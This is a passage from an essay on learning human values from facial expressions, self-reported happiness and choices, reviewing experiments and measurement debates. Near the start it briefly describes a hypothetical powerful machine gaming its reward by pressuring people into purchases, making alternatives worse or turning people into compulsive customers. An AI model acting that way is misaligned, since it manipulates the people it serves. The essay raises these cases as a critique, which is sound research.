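Hibbard complained in 2003 that Yudkowsky's argument would work against any values defined by something observable. If so, it should also work against values defined by actions. For example, it should apply if engineers replaced the happiness recogniser with one that detects voluntary actions, and rewarded a powerful machine for every purchase the recogniser classified as voluntary.

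Unlabelled cases would be at least as troublesome for voluntary action as they are for smiles, because a smile is visible and the alternatives that make an action voluntary often are not. Engineers could label buying a week's groceries as voluntary and handing over a wallet at knifepoint as forced. They might have no label for a purchase made after a machine had talked to the buyer every evening for a month, trying one argument after another until one worked. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support was the subject of a long legal dispute. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support was murder, since nobody in ancient Greece was on life support.

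The second objection is slightly weaker for voluntary purchases. A smile wired onto a face is still a smile, but a purchase made under threat or sedation isn't voluntary. Requiring purchases to be voluntary therefore rules out some of the easiest ways to produce them. But the machine could still increase their number by making every alternative slightly worse or splitting one purchase into twenty. It could also turn people into eager customers who choose freely and constantly, as Hibbard described in 2012.

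Both objections therefore apply to any signal that a machine is rewarded for producing, and much less to a signal it uses as evidence. A host who has just tickled a guest doesn't take the laughter as a sign that the guest is enjoying the party. A machine with a correct account of the guest would likewise discount the laugh, as well as a purchase it had pressured him into making. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the machine can't get such an account from observation alone.

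### Teaching Mario with a face

Researchers have since built small systems that use faces in each of these ways. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions one that resembles Hibbard's second stage. Its designers modelled how likely a person was to smile at each point in a task, then pushed a learning agent towards whatever made a smile more likely, which helped it explore. The paper also cites Jaques and colleagues (2018), who used facial feedback to improve a neural network that draws sketches, and another group that used people's biomagnetic signals as feedback.

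Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) ran the largest of the early experiments, reported in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, with 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 at a science museum in Amsterdam. Each visitor had up to 15 minutes to train a program to play a version of the video game Super Mario Bros. They used a method called TAMER, in which a person watches the program play and presses one key for approval (+1) or another for disapproval (−1). Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads the credit for each press over the last few moves according to how long reactions usually take. It then learns to predict how much approval each move would get in each situation, and makes the move with the highest prediction.

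Li and colleagues were interested in faces because people tire of pressing keys. In their study, as in earlier ones, trainers gave more and more feedback at the start and far less later, but their faces stayed in view of the camera throughout.

Li and colleagues had 498 trainers in four groups, after excluding people who had misunderstood the task, interrupted their relatives or otherwise spoiled the data. They told two of the groups that the program would also learn from their facial expressions. In fact it learned only from their key presses, because reading faces reliably in real time was too hard. Two of the four groups saw a leaderboard comparing them with the friends or relatives training alongside them.

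Li and colleagues then trained a neural network on two-second video clips around each of about 207,000 key presses, to predict from the person's face which key they had pressed. They tested it only on people who were not in the training data. Random guesses were right about half the time.

| Group | Trainers | Key guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 109 | 66% |
| Told that faces count | 100 | 70% |
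| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% |
| Told that faces count, with leaderboard | 154 | 78% |

The network did best with people who had been asked to make faces and were competing against someone. People who simply reacted gave it much less useful information, although a machine could collect reactions like theirs without asking them to do anything extra.

To test whether a program could learn from faces alone, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded training sessions and replaced each key press with the network's guess. For the first three groups, the resulting programs scored only a little better than programs trained on random feedback. For the fourth, they reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 for programs trained on the actual key presses, all weighted equally. Li and colleagues conclude that learning from faces alone is possible. The result is modest, since the game awards 100 points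 for finishing a level. The network also had help that it would not have elsewhere, because it was shown a face only when the person had just judged the program's play. It therefore did not have to distinguish a smile about Mario from a smile about something else, such as a brother's remark.

All the players' scores also fell partway through training because many trainers, after teaching Mario to run to the right, taught him things like picking up mushrooms, which earns no points. A trainer who wanted Mario to pick up mushrooms could have been succeeding while the score fell.

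The Mario experiment can't show that faces are a better guide than actions to what people want, because it used key presses, which are deliberate choices, as the correct answers when training the network. If a face and a key press disagreed, the study counted the face as wrong. Li and colleagues also cite a study in which a program used the faces of 22 students to predict their decisions in strategic games, and did so better than human observers, so faces evidently carry some information about choices.

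### Reactions from people who were not teaching

Cui and colleagues wanted to learn from people who were not trying to teach. They had 17 people watch a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's score. They knew only that the researchers were recording their reactions "for research purposes".

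Researchers usually don't know what an observer wants, so they can't check what a machine infers from her face. The payment let Cui and colleagues assume that everyone wanted the taxi to earn money, and label each reaction with the points the taxi had just gained or lost.

Before training a network, the six authors tried the task themselves. Each watched the observers' faces next to a version of the game with the objects disguised, and tried to rank the three objects by value. On average they ordered about 60 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best scored about 78 per cent and one did worse than chance, so if the information is there, most people are poor at extracting it.

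The network learned to turn a few moments of facial and head movement into a probability for each of the three rewards. Its input included no information about the game, so in principle it could work with other tasks. A separate calculation then used these probabilities as evidence about which object carried which reward. The three rewards can be assigned to the three objects in six ways, which start out equally likely. Suppose the taxi hits an object and, from the observer's face, the network gives a probability of 0.6 to −5, 0.3 to −1 and 0.1 to +6. Each of the two assignments in which that object is worth −5 then rises from about 0.17 to 0.3. The taxi drives according to the most probable assignment, and the next reaction updates the probabilities again.

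Unlike Hibbard's design, this is value learning. A smile only changes the taxi's beliefs about what passengers are worth, so the taxi gains nothing by making its observer smile.

The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on held-out recordings of the same 17 people. Cui and colleagues then tested it live on ten new people, for one game each. The taxi earned more than a random driver in nine of the games. In seven games, it ended up giving the highest probability to values that lead to the best driving. The sample is small, and a random driver is easy to beat.

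They also had 14 of the original observers watch a robot arm sort rubbish. The arm was supposed to put only cans in the recycling bin. Averaged across observers, the network's scores for eight recordings of the arm matched its actual performance fairly well. The network had never trained on this task, so something about pleased and displeased faces carried over from the taxi task. However, the network only scored recordings, and the robot did not learn from the scores.

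All these observers sat in an isolated room with nothing to look at but the machine, and they had money depending on it. Cui and colleagues note that people normally have tasks of their own, so a system outside the laboratory would first have to infer what a reaction was about. They also warn that companies could read people's faces without consent to make advertisements or political messages more persuasive. People who know a machine is watching, they add, may put on expressions to manipulate it. This weakens a common argument for affective signals, that people can't easily fake them.

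### How often faces match feelings

Hibbard's recogniser and many commercial products assume that particular feelings produce particular expressions. Psychologists have tested this by recording people's faces during emotional events. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) review the evidence for six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They cite an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in about 19 per cent of emotional events. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measured emotion was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

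Later analyses give similar figures. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, found that emotions occurred with the complete expected expressions at an average rate of 0.13, or 0.23 including partial expressions, and that the correlation was 0.30. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* cites a larger analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 people, with a rate of 0.22 and a correlation of 0.31.

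Psychologists disagree about what these numbers mean. Durán and Fernández-Dols conclude that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their expected facial expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to them, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the association is stronger than 76 per cent of those found by other meta-analyses in social and personality psychology, and argues that it would have been stronger had the analysis counted amusement as happiness.

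Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A psychologist testing a theory wants to know whether faces and feelings are connected, and a correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that they are. But at that correlation, differences in one account for only about 9 per cent of the differences in the other, and an engineer who wants to read one person's feelings from one expression needs a much closer connection.

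The engineer also needs to know how often people make the face without having the feeling, and Barrett and colleagues found that most studies do not report this. Suppose a machine starts with a 50 per cent probability that a party guest is enjoying himself, and that guests who are enjoying themselves show the expected smile one time in five. If other guests show it one time in twenty, seeing the smile raises the probability of enjoyment to 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. If the others smile just as often out of politeness, the probability stays at 50 per cent. The absence of a smile is weak evidence in the first case, where it lowers the probability only to about 46 per cent, and no evidence in the second.

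The available evidence suggests that smiles have many causes. A Duchenne smile, which lifts the mouth and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, is often taken as the sign of genuine happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners made a Duchenne smile in one study and 25 of 119 in the other, and interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than reported happiness did. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which people smiled during a frustrating task as well as a delightful one.

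As with habits, more data would not correct an error that is always in the same direction. A machine that watched a million winners would estimate their expressions very precisely, but those expressions depend heavily on who is looking at the winners.

Barrett and colleagues report that posed faces fit the stereotypes of emotional expression much better than spontaneous ones do. This may help to explain why Li and colleagues' network did best with trainers who were performing for it. A recogniser that learns from posed photographs could score well in testing and then do badly on people who are reacting spontaneously.

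It also matters who labels the photographs. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* compares how Americans and the Hadza, a people of Tanzania, name the emotions in posed faces. The Americans consistently gave the expected names. The Hadza did no better than chance on four of the six faces, although 65 per cent of them called a scowl angry. A recogniser trained on American labels would apply them to everyone, including people who don't share the American convention.

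None of this rules out a method like Cui and colleagues', which doesn't label emotions. Their network learned how people's faces move when a taxi they have a financial stake in does well or badly. Most other causes of a smile are absent in that setting, so an expression that would be ambiguous at a party is fairly informative. A recogniser meant to work anywhere, as Hibbard wanted, would still face that ambiguity.

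Happiness covers many feelings, some of which involve smiling more than others. Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026), in *More than just smiling*, asked 163 Dutch speakers to sit alone with a camera and describe occasions when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had shown each emotion most strongly. Smiling was distinctive of only eight emotions, including amusement, elation and sensory pleasure. Nine others, including hope, gratitude and determination, had other distinctive movements, such as raised eyebrows or a raised chin. The researchers found no distinctive movement for the remaining five, which included admiration and awe.

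People often smiled while describing the other emotions too, and the differences were small. But a machine rewarded for smiles would still get more reward for amusing people than for giving them hope, even if its designers never decided that amusement was worth more.

Manokara and colleagues also checked their face-reading software against a trained human coder. The two agreed acceptably on only 10 of the 25 facial movements that the software is supposed to detect, and the researchers discarded the other 15. There was only one coder, so some of the disagreement may be due to the coder's mistakes rather than the software's.

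## Reported happiness and actual choices

An engineer who doubts that a camera can read feelings could ask people about them instead. Kaiser and Oswald (2022) point out in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* that the British statistics office already asks hundreds of thousands of people to rate their happiness from 0 to 10, and that doctors ask patients to put a number on their pain. Neither happiness nor pain has a unit of measurement, so a machine that learned from these ratings would depend on people's ability to turn a feeling into a number.

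### What the questions ask

Researchers ask about happiness in three main ways. In a momentary report, people say how they feel right now, for example when prompted by phone several times a day. In a remembered report, they judge a past experience as a whole. In a life-satisfaction report, they rate their whole life, usually on a scale such as 0 to 10.

Answers to different questions about happiness can differ even when people answer carefully and honestly. Someone with a new baby might report exhaustion at most moments of the week, remember the week fondly, and rate her life 9 out of 10. Pomona College's *Experienced Utility* (2023), a set of course notes on work by Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger, recommends using remembered feelings to predict what people will do next and momentary feelings to learn how their days go. Anyone who trains a machine on self-reports has to pick one of these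 questions, and the machine will learn to improve the answers to that question.

### How steady the answers are

If a person's answers about her happiness change a lot while her life stays the same, at least one of them is a poor guide to how she is doing. Krueger and David Schkade (2008) interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart, for *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*. The correlation between the women's answers in the two interviews was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for the balance of good over bad feelings during a day that each woman reconstructed from memory. Answers about income and education are usually more consistent.

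*Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being* repeats the exercise with an average gap of about 27 days. Single questions about life satisfaction had a correlation of about 0.67, while a scale that combines five questions reached about 0.80. The calculation treats each answer as a true value plus a random error:

y = y* + ε

If the errors in the two interviews are unrelated and the true value did not change between them, the correlation equals the share of the variation between people that is real. A correlation of 0.67 means about a third of the variation is noise. Averaging two answers from each person would raise the correlation to 0.80, and averaging four would raise it to 0.89, so this kind of noise is a small problem for a company that can ask its users repeatedly.

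However, the method can make a question look less or more reliable than it is. If someone's life improves between the interviews, the calculation counts the change in their answers as error. A person who answers 8 to everything, out of politeness or boredom, is scored as perfectly consistent.

### Whether the numbers measure amounts

A happiness score depends on how a person feels and on how she translates the feeling into a number. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls this translation a reporting function and gives two conditions for treating scores as comparable amounts. Each extra point must stand for the same increase in feeling, and a given score must mean the same thing for different people and at different times.

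The survey answers "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" rank three states but don't measure the distances between them. Suppose everyone in one village says they are "pretty happy", while in another village half the people say "very happy" and half say "not too happy". If the answers score 3, 2 and 1, both villages average 2. But if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" is bigger than the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy", the first village is happier on average, and if it is smaller, the second is.

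The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang turned this into a general objection in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019). They work out when answers alone can show that one group is happier on average than another. With three possible answers, nobody in the happier group may give the lowest answer and nobody in the other group may give the highest. The share of the happier group giving the highest answer must be at least as large as the share of the other group giving the middle one. Real groups almost never meet these conditions.

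Economists usually get further by assuming that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this settles the matter only if the curves are exactly equally wide. Otherwise, someone can stretch the scale until the order of the averages changes. One way is to replace each level of happiness h with exp(c × h), which spreads out the top of the scale. A group with mean μ and variance σ² on the old scale then has an average of

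exp(cμ + ½c²σ²)

Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and group B has a mean of 0.9 and a variance of 1.2. A is ahead on the original scale. At c = 1, the exponent is 1.5 for both groups, so they tie. At any larger c, B is ahead, because the stretching gives more weight to very happy people and B has more of them. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) note for comparison that a c of about 1.29 would make happiness as unequally distributed as American incomes.

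They applied the method to nine well-known findings, including ones on marriage, children, disability and age, and could reverse all of them. Where the data allowed, they also tested whether different groups translate feelings into answers in the same way, assuming that feelings follow a bell curve or a stretched version of one. Every test suggested that the groups do so differently.

### How much stretching it takes

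One of the nine findings is that Americans did not get happier on average as the country got richer between 1973 and 2006. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, found in the same data that for each 2.7-fold rise in income per head, the share of "very happy" answers fell by about 5.4 percentage points and the share of "not too happy" answers by about 2.5. Average happiness went down slightly if the steps between answers are equal, but went up if the step between the lower two answers is more than 2.11 times the step between the upper two.

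Kaiser and Vendrik say the reversal is possible because people moved away from both ends of the scale. When a change moves answers only upwards, no choice of distances between answers can turn it into a loss. Kaiser and Vendrik also found that neither the fall nor the rise was statistically significant, however large they made the lower step. Bond and Lang found a significant rise because their method also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. In German survey data, Kaiser and Vendrik judged reversals impossible or implausible for nearly all the usual influences on happiness.

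Response times offer another way to recover the distances. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, start from the observation that people answer faster when their feeling lies far from the boundary between two answers. Someone who hesitates before saying "very happy" is therefore probably closer to the edge of that category than someone who says it at once. In an online survey, they confirmed this pattern in response times and found some evidence that happiness is distributed in a way that makes ordinary statistical methods valid.

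*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2026) gives the fullest reply so far. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure how far a scale departs from equal steps by dividing the standard deviation of its steps by the largest value that standard deviation could have. Equal steps score 0, and a scale on which a single step covers the whole range scores 1. A scale with the lower step of 2.11 that erases the American finding scores about 0.36. Their experiments suggest that most people depart from equal steps only mildly, though Kaiser and Vendrik thought the departures were larger on scales with as few as three answers, such as the American one.

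Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals, with more than 28,000 estimates. If every order-preserving scale is allowed, changing the scale could reverse the direction of about 60 per cent of the results. If only plausible scales are allowed, the figure is about 25 per cent. Highly statistically significant results mostly held up, while those just inside the usual limit for significance were fragile. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close scores come to being amounts, rather than whether they are amounts or mere rankings. On this evidence they come fairly close, although the share of results that plausible scales could reverse is still large.

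A learning machine has a harder task than most of those papers because it has to make trade-offs. Suppose it advises someone on whether to take a better-paid but less secure job. It needs an estimate of how much extra income makes up for a given risk of unemployment, and Kaiser and Lepinteur found that this ratio changes a great deal even under plausible scales. The machine could therefore give bad advice even if surveys provided strong evidence that unemployment is bad and income is good.

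Choices have a similar weakness, because the noisy-choice formula shows how much more a person values one option than another only after someone has decided how noisy the person's choices are. Prices give choices a common unit, but $100 means more to a poor person than to a rich one. Bond and Lang's objection is therefore a weaker reason for a designer to prefer choices than it first seems.

### What unhappy people do next

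Nobody can check directly whether someone reported a feeling correctly, so Kaiser and Oswald looked at what people did afterwards. If the ratings reflect how people feel, those who give low ones should be more likely to leave the situation they rated.

Kaiser and Oswald used about 700,000 observations from surveys that follow the same people for many years in Britain, Germany and Australia. Each year, people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health. The researchers checked whether, by the following year, each person had moved house, separated, changed jobs or been in hospital. In all four areas and all three countries, people who were less satisfied were more likely to have done so. The relationship was nearly linear, except for separations in Britain, and it remained when the researchers compared each person only with their own average and adjusted for changes in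 income and family. According to Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive of Their Behavior*, people who gave their job 6 out of 7 had about a 10 per cent chance of quitting.

Kaiser and Oswald also compared how well the single satisfaction number predicted leaving with how well a large set of facts about each person did, including income, education, employment and marital status. The satisfaction number predicted better in 9 of 12 comparisons, usually by a small margin. For moving house in Germany, the two models explained 9.1 and 8.9 per cent of the variation. Satisfaction had its clearest advantage for changing jobs in Britain, at 4.4 per cent against 2.0. Both models also included a baseline for each person, age and survey year, so these totals overstate what satisfaction or income contributed. The result is stronger evidence that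 the satisfaction numbers carry information than that they can predict what a particular person will do.

Some of these departures were not the person's own decision either. Kaiser and Oswald accept that a doctor or relative may have sent someone to hospital, and a partner can end a relationship that the other person wanted to keep.

Reported feelings that predict actions are useful even to a machine that can observe the actions, because most dissatisfied people do not leave within a year. Suppose one in four does. A machine that treats staying as approval would wrongly count the other three as satisfied, and would detect the fourth person's dissatisfaction only after she left, although asking her could have revealed it a year earlier.

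Kaiser and Oswald's results suggest that decision utility (inferred from what people choose) and experienced utility (how people feel) usually move together. Cases where they diverge show which of the two would mislead a machine learning human values, and why.

### Choosing more pain

In a 1993 study, *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues asked 32 men to hold a hand in painfully cold water in two trials, using a different hand for each. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds while the water gradually warmed to 15°C, which was still painful, but less so. The men recorded their discomfort throughout both trials.

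The researchers then let the men choose which trial to repeat. Twenty-two of them, or 69 per cent, chose the long one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and more. The usual explanation is that people remember an experience by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted, so the men preferred the long trial because it ended better.

A machine that learned from the men's choices would conclude that they prefer 90 seconds of pain to 60. A machine that learned from what they said afterwards about which trial was worse would conclude the same, because they generally remembered the long one as less unpleasant. Only the readings taken during the trials would correct the mistake. The experiment gives little support to self-reports in general, because the men's choices agreed with their remembered reports and not with their momentary ones.

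Someone who trusts choices could reply that the men had good reason to care about the ending, because half a minute of mild discomfort is soon over, while a memory may last for years. That reply is weaker because nobody told the men how long each trial was, and many had probably misjudged it. If a man thought the long trial contained less pain, he was trying to avoid pain but had the facts wrong. A machine could find that kind of error only if it had a model of his memory.

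### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found evidence that an animal can enjoy food without seeking it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one, so researchers can estimate how much a rat enjoys a taste separately from how hard it works to get it. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward* (1998), Berridge and Terry Robinson describe rats that had lost almost all the dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the brain areas involved in reward. The rats stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. But when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever.

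Animals can also pursue a reward more strongly without enjoying it more. Peciña, Cagniard and colleagues (2003) studied mutant mice with about 170 per cent of the normal level of dopamine. These mice ran faster than ordinary mice towards a sweet reward and were harder to distract, but showed no more signs of enjoying it. Berridge calls the motivation to pursue a reward "wanting" and the enjoyment of it "liking". Animals mostly pursue what they enjoy, but wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain systems.

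Something similar may happen in people. In a small 1991 experiment by Lamb and colleagues, men with a history of heroin use could press a lever to earn injections. They worked for a dose of morphine so low that they reported no effect from it, but not for a placebo. To a machine that counted lever presses, the low dose would look valuable, even though the men's reports gave no sign that they got anything out of it.

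The animal evidence has the same weakness as the research on human faces, because both depend on what an expression means. Rats lick their lips at sugar even after surgeons have disconnected most of the forebrain, so some of these reactions may be reflexes without pleasure. A defender of learning from choices could add that destroying a rat's dopamine is weak evidence about how people buy groceries. This objection fairly limits claims about how often wanting and liking diverge. It doesn't help a machine that serves people with addictions, or one whose product works by strengthening the urge to come back, because its behavioural data would look best where wanting and liking diverged most.

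### Choosing against expected happiness

Morphine and cold water are unusual cases, but even when people choose with care, they often pass over the option they think would make them happier. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this with about 2,700 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, students at Cornell University, and adults in a national telephone survey. They described pairs of options and asked people which one they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. In one scenario, a job pays $80,000 and leaves time for about seven and a half hours of sleep, while another pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows less sleep.

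About 83 per cent of the time, people gave the same answer when asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. The mismatches did not look random. Even after Benjamin and colleagues accounted for expected happiness, people's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to explain their choices.

UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that people are not mistaken when they make choices that leave them less happy, and that scientists have misunderstood what people want. If so, a machine that learned only from reports of happiness would misunderstand it too. It might talk someone out of a demanding career that she wanted for the sake of her family.

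A supporter of self-reports can answer that the participants were predicting their happiness, and that nobody took the $140,000 job or measured whether the predictions came true. People may also overestimate how much status and control will matter to them once they are used to a new life. But if their predictions are poor, their choices are affected too, because choices have to rely on the same predictions.

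### When choosing is itself unpleasant

Making a choice can itself cause feelings. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) describes Norma, who has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would feel guilty about leaving him with nothing, so she always splits it equally, but she secretly hopes that somebody else will decide and give it all to her.

In an invented example, a person values an equal split of some money at 5 and having all of it at 10, but choosing to keep it all brings guilt that subtracts 8. Keeping everything is then worth only 2 to her, so she shares. If someone else gives her everything, she gets the full 10. None of her choices can reveal that value, because even if she could choose to have a third party give her everything, she would feel responsible for that choice.

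Bernheim and colleagues put the point generally. Let X be the set of options a person faces and x the one she picks, and suppose her choices maximise U(X, x). They would also maximise U(X, x) + W(X), where W(X) can be any amount that depends only on the options she had, because adding the same amount to every option leaves the best one unchanged. So even if she never makes a mistake, her choices cannot show whether she is better off with one set of options than with another, which is what a machine needs to determine when it decides what to offer people.

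Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment in which people divided money with a partner, or a computer divided it for them. They asked people what feelings they expected from each outcome, such as guilt and satisfaction with the money, and used their choices to estimate how much each feeling mattered to them. By this measure, people were better off with any given division when the computer had picked it without showing the alternative, especially if the division was unequal. Judging by choices alone would therefore exaggerate how much people gain from equality, sometimes enough to rank two divisions in the wrong order.

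Reports of happiness and satisfaction did not solve the problem, since they also ranked the outcomes differently from the combined measure. Other feelings helped predict people's choices even when the researchers held happiness and satisfaction fixed. On this evidence, both choices and reports of happiness and satisfaction are misleading. But the combined measure takes its weights from choices, so it could not have shown that people give guilt too much weight when they choose.

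In separate surveys, people told Bernheim and colleagues that unpleasant emotions lead them to put off decisions about money, health and careers, and that they would make better financial decisions if they spent more time planning. A customer might ignore her pension for ten years because she dreads looking at it, and a machine that saw only her behavior might infer that she was happy with it.

### The price of leaving Facebook

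Social media allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can pay people to stop using them and then ask how they feel. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked each for the lowest payment she would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks. The procedure gave people a reason to answer honestly, because anyone who asked for too much could miss out on a payment she would have accepted. The median answer was about $100.

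The researchers then randomly chose who would deactivate among the roughly 1,660 people whose price was below $102. Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the people who stayed, enough to move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

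The two signals conflict on whether four weeks of Facebook is good for its users. A machine that learned from prices would value it at $100 for a typical user and give high priority to providing it, while one that learned from the surveys would count it as slightly harmful.

After people had tried life without Facebook, their choices came closer to their reported feelings, which gives the surveys some support. Several weeks after the payments ended, those who had deactivated were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the others, and they put a lower price on it. This suggests that some of the original $100 reflected habit, or a wrong guess about what leaving would be like.

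But they moved only part of the way, and most people went back to Facebook. Those who left also knew less about the news, which is a loss to someone who wants to be informed, even if it makes her no less cheerful. A defender of choice can say that people valued Facebook for things the well-being questions did not cover. Participants knew whether they had deactivated, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The trial also left out the people who had asked for the most money to deactivate, who might have missed Facebook more.

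*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025) reports a similar result from a much larger trial, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, before the 2020 presidential election. Some deactivated for six weeks and the others for just the first week. An index of happiness, anxiety and depression improved by 0.060 standard deviations for the longer break from Facebook and by 0.041 for the longer break from Instagram. These effects are smaller than in 2018, and either would move a person up by only about two percentiles. With this many participants, the direction of the effects is fairly certain, but a feed that reduces its users' happiness so little could easily be worth it to them for other reasons.

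### Wishing that nobody used it

People may also use a platform mainly because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. The students wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 to have everyone at their university, themselves included, deactivated from TikTok, and $10 for Instagram.

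Both answers can be sincere, because a student who leaves alone misses the jokes and invitations that the others are sharing, but if everyone leaves, there is nothing to miss. A platform only records what students do while the others are still there. They log in every day, so a machine that treats logging in as approval would count the platform as a success, even though many of them would pay to close it.

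The researchers found the trap by offering students a different choice, with money at stake, so the result doesn't show that feelings are better evidence than actions. The students' feelings might have been harder to interpret, because a survey could have found that they were unhappy with TikTok without showing whether they wanted to leave it, change it or have everyone leave together. The ordinary record of use is misleading because no one in it had the chance to choose for the group. Bernheim and colleagues describe this problem, in which choices made from one set of options don't show whether a person would rather have had another set.

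Companies could reply that the second question is too hypothetical to rely on. Few students have lived at a university without social media, so they were putting a price on something they had to imagine. The people who asked for $100 to leave Facebook also had to imagine being without it, and their estimates changed once they had tried it.

### How often choice and feeling agree

The best available estimate of how often choice and expected happiness agree is Benjamin and colleagues' 83 per cent. With only two options, people answering both questions at random would agree half the time, so the connection is weaker than the figure suggests. But some of the disagreement is probably carelessness. If people gave an answer they didn't mean 5 per cent of the time on each question, that alone would produce disagreement in about 9.5 per cent of cases, and their considered answers would agree about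 91 per cent of the time. For ordinary decisions that people have time to think about, a reasonable estimate is that choice and expected happiness agree 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

Agreement between people's choices and the happiness they actually feel is probably lower, because their expectations can be wrong. In the cold-water experiment, only 31 per cent chose the trial with less pain. But Kahneman and colleagues designed that experiment to make choices differ from felt happiness, so it shows how low agreement can be but not how often it is that low. The social media trials measure averages, and a small average gain could mean that leaving made many people feel better and nearly as many feel worse.

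A single rate of agreement between choice and feeling would also be misleading for a machine that learns more from behaviour that takes up more time. Suppose that nine in ten of a person's decisions are considered, and choice and feeling agree in 90 per cent of these. The rest are impulses to check her phone, where they agree in 30 per cent. Overall they agree in 84 per cent of her decisions, about as often as Benjamin and colleagues found. But if the phone takes up half of her recorded hours, and the machine weights every hour equally, the rate of agreement in its data falls to 60 per cent.

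## What people perceive when they act or feel

Some of the men in the cold-water experiment may have chosen more pain because they misjudged how long each trial lasted. False beliefs affect feelings as well as choices, since people react to what they think has happened.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A, so he asks for box A. A machine that recorded only his request would learn that he prefers box A to box B. To learn that he wants the diamond, it would have to know that he thought the diamond was in A. As with Alice's call at poker, the opposite goal and the opposite belief would explain his request equally well. A man who wanted to avoid the diamond and thought it was in B would also ask for A.

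In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the request Fred's decision and the wish behind it his volition. He gives four reasons why handing over box A would not really help Fred. Fred will be disappointed when he opens it. He will look back and wish he had picked B. He wanted the box with the diamond, and named A only because of his guess. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B.

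Fred's disappointment and regret depend on him finding out. If somebody had put a piece of cut glass in box A, he might take it for a diamond and be delighted. A camera would record his smile, and he would report being satisfied in a survey the next day, even though he wanted a diamond and got glass.

Choice, feeling and welfare therefore depend on different things:

- A person chooses the option with the highest expected value under her own beliefs, Σ b(s) × V(option, s), where b(s) is the probability she gives to the world being in state s, and V is the value to her of the option in that state.
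- Her feeling depends on the value of the outcome she perceives.
- Her welfare may depend on the value of the outcome as it is.

Suppose a diamond is worth 100 to Fred and anything else is worth 0, and he is 70 per cent sure that the diamond is in A.

| What happens | Expected value when he chooses | Value of what he thinks he got | Value of what he got |
|---|---|---|---|
| He takes A and finds it empty | 70 | 0 | 0 |
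| He takes A and mistakes glass for the diamond | 70 | 100 | 0 |
| He takes B and finds the diamond | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| He takes B and mistakes the diamond for glass | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A behavioural signal reflects the first column of numbers, and an affective signal reflects the second. People disagree about whether the last column measures Fred's welfare, because someone who thinks that only experiences matter would say the glass has made him as well off as the diamond would have.

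An observer who knows where the diamond is could tell Fred, open both boxes, or quietly move the diamond into A. Yudkowsky warns people not to act on what they suppose a friend's volition to be beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people guess badly and like to interfere. Telling Fred also helps a machine learn. If he then changes his request to B, the machine has good evidence that he wanted the diamond and was wrong about where it was.

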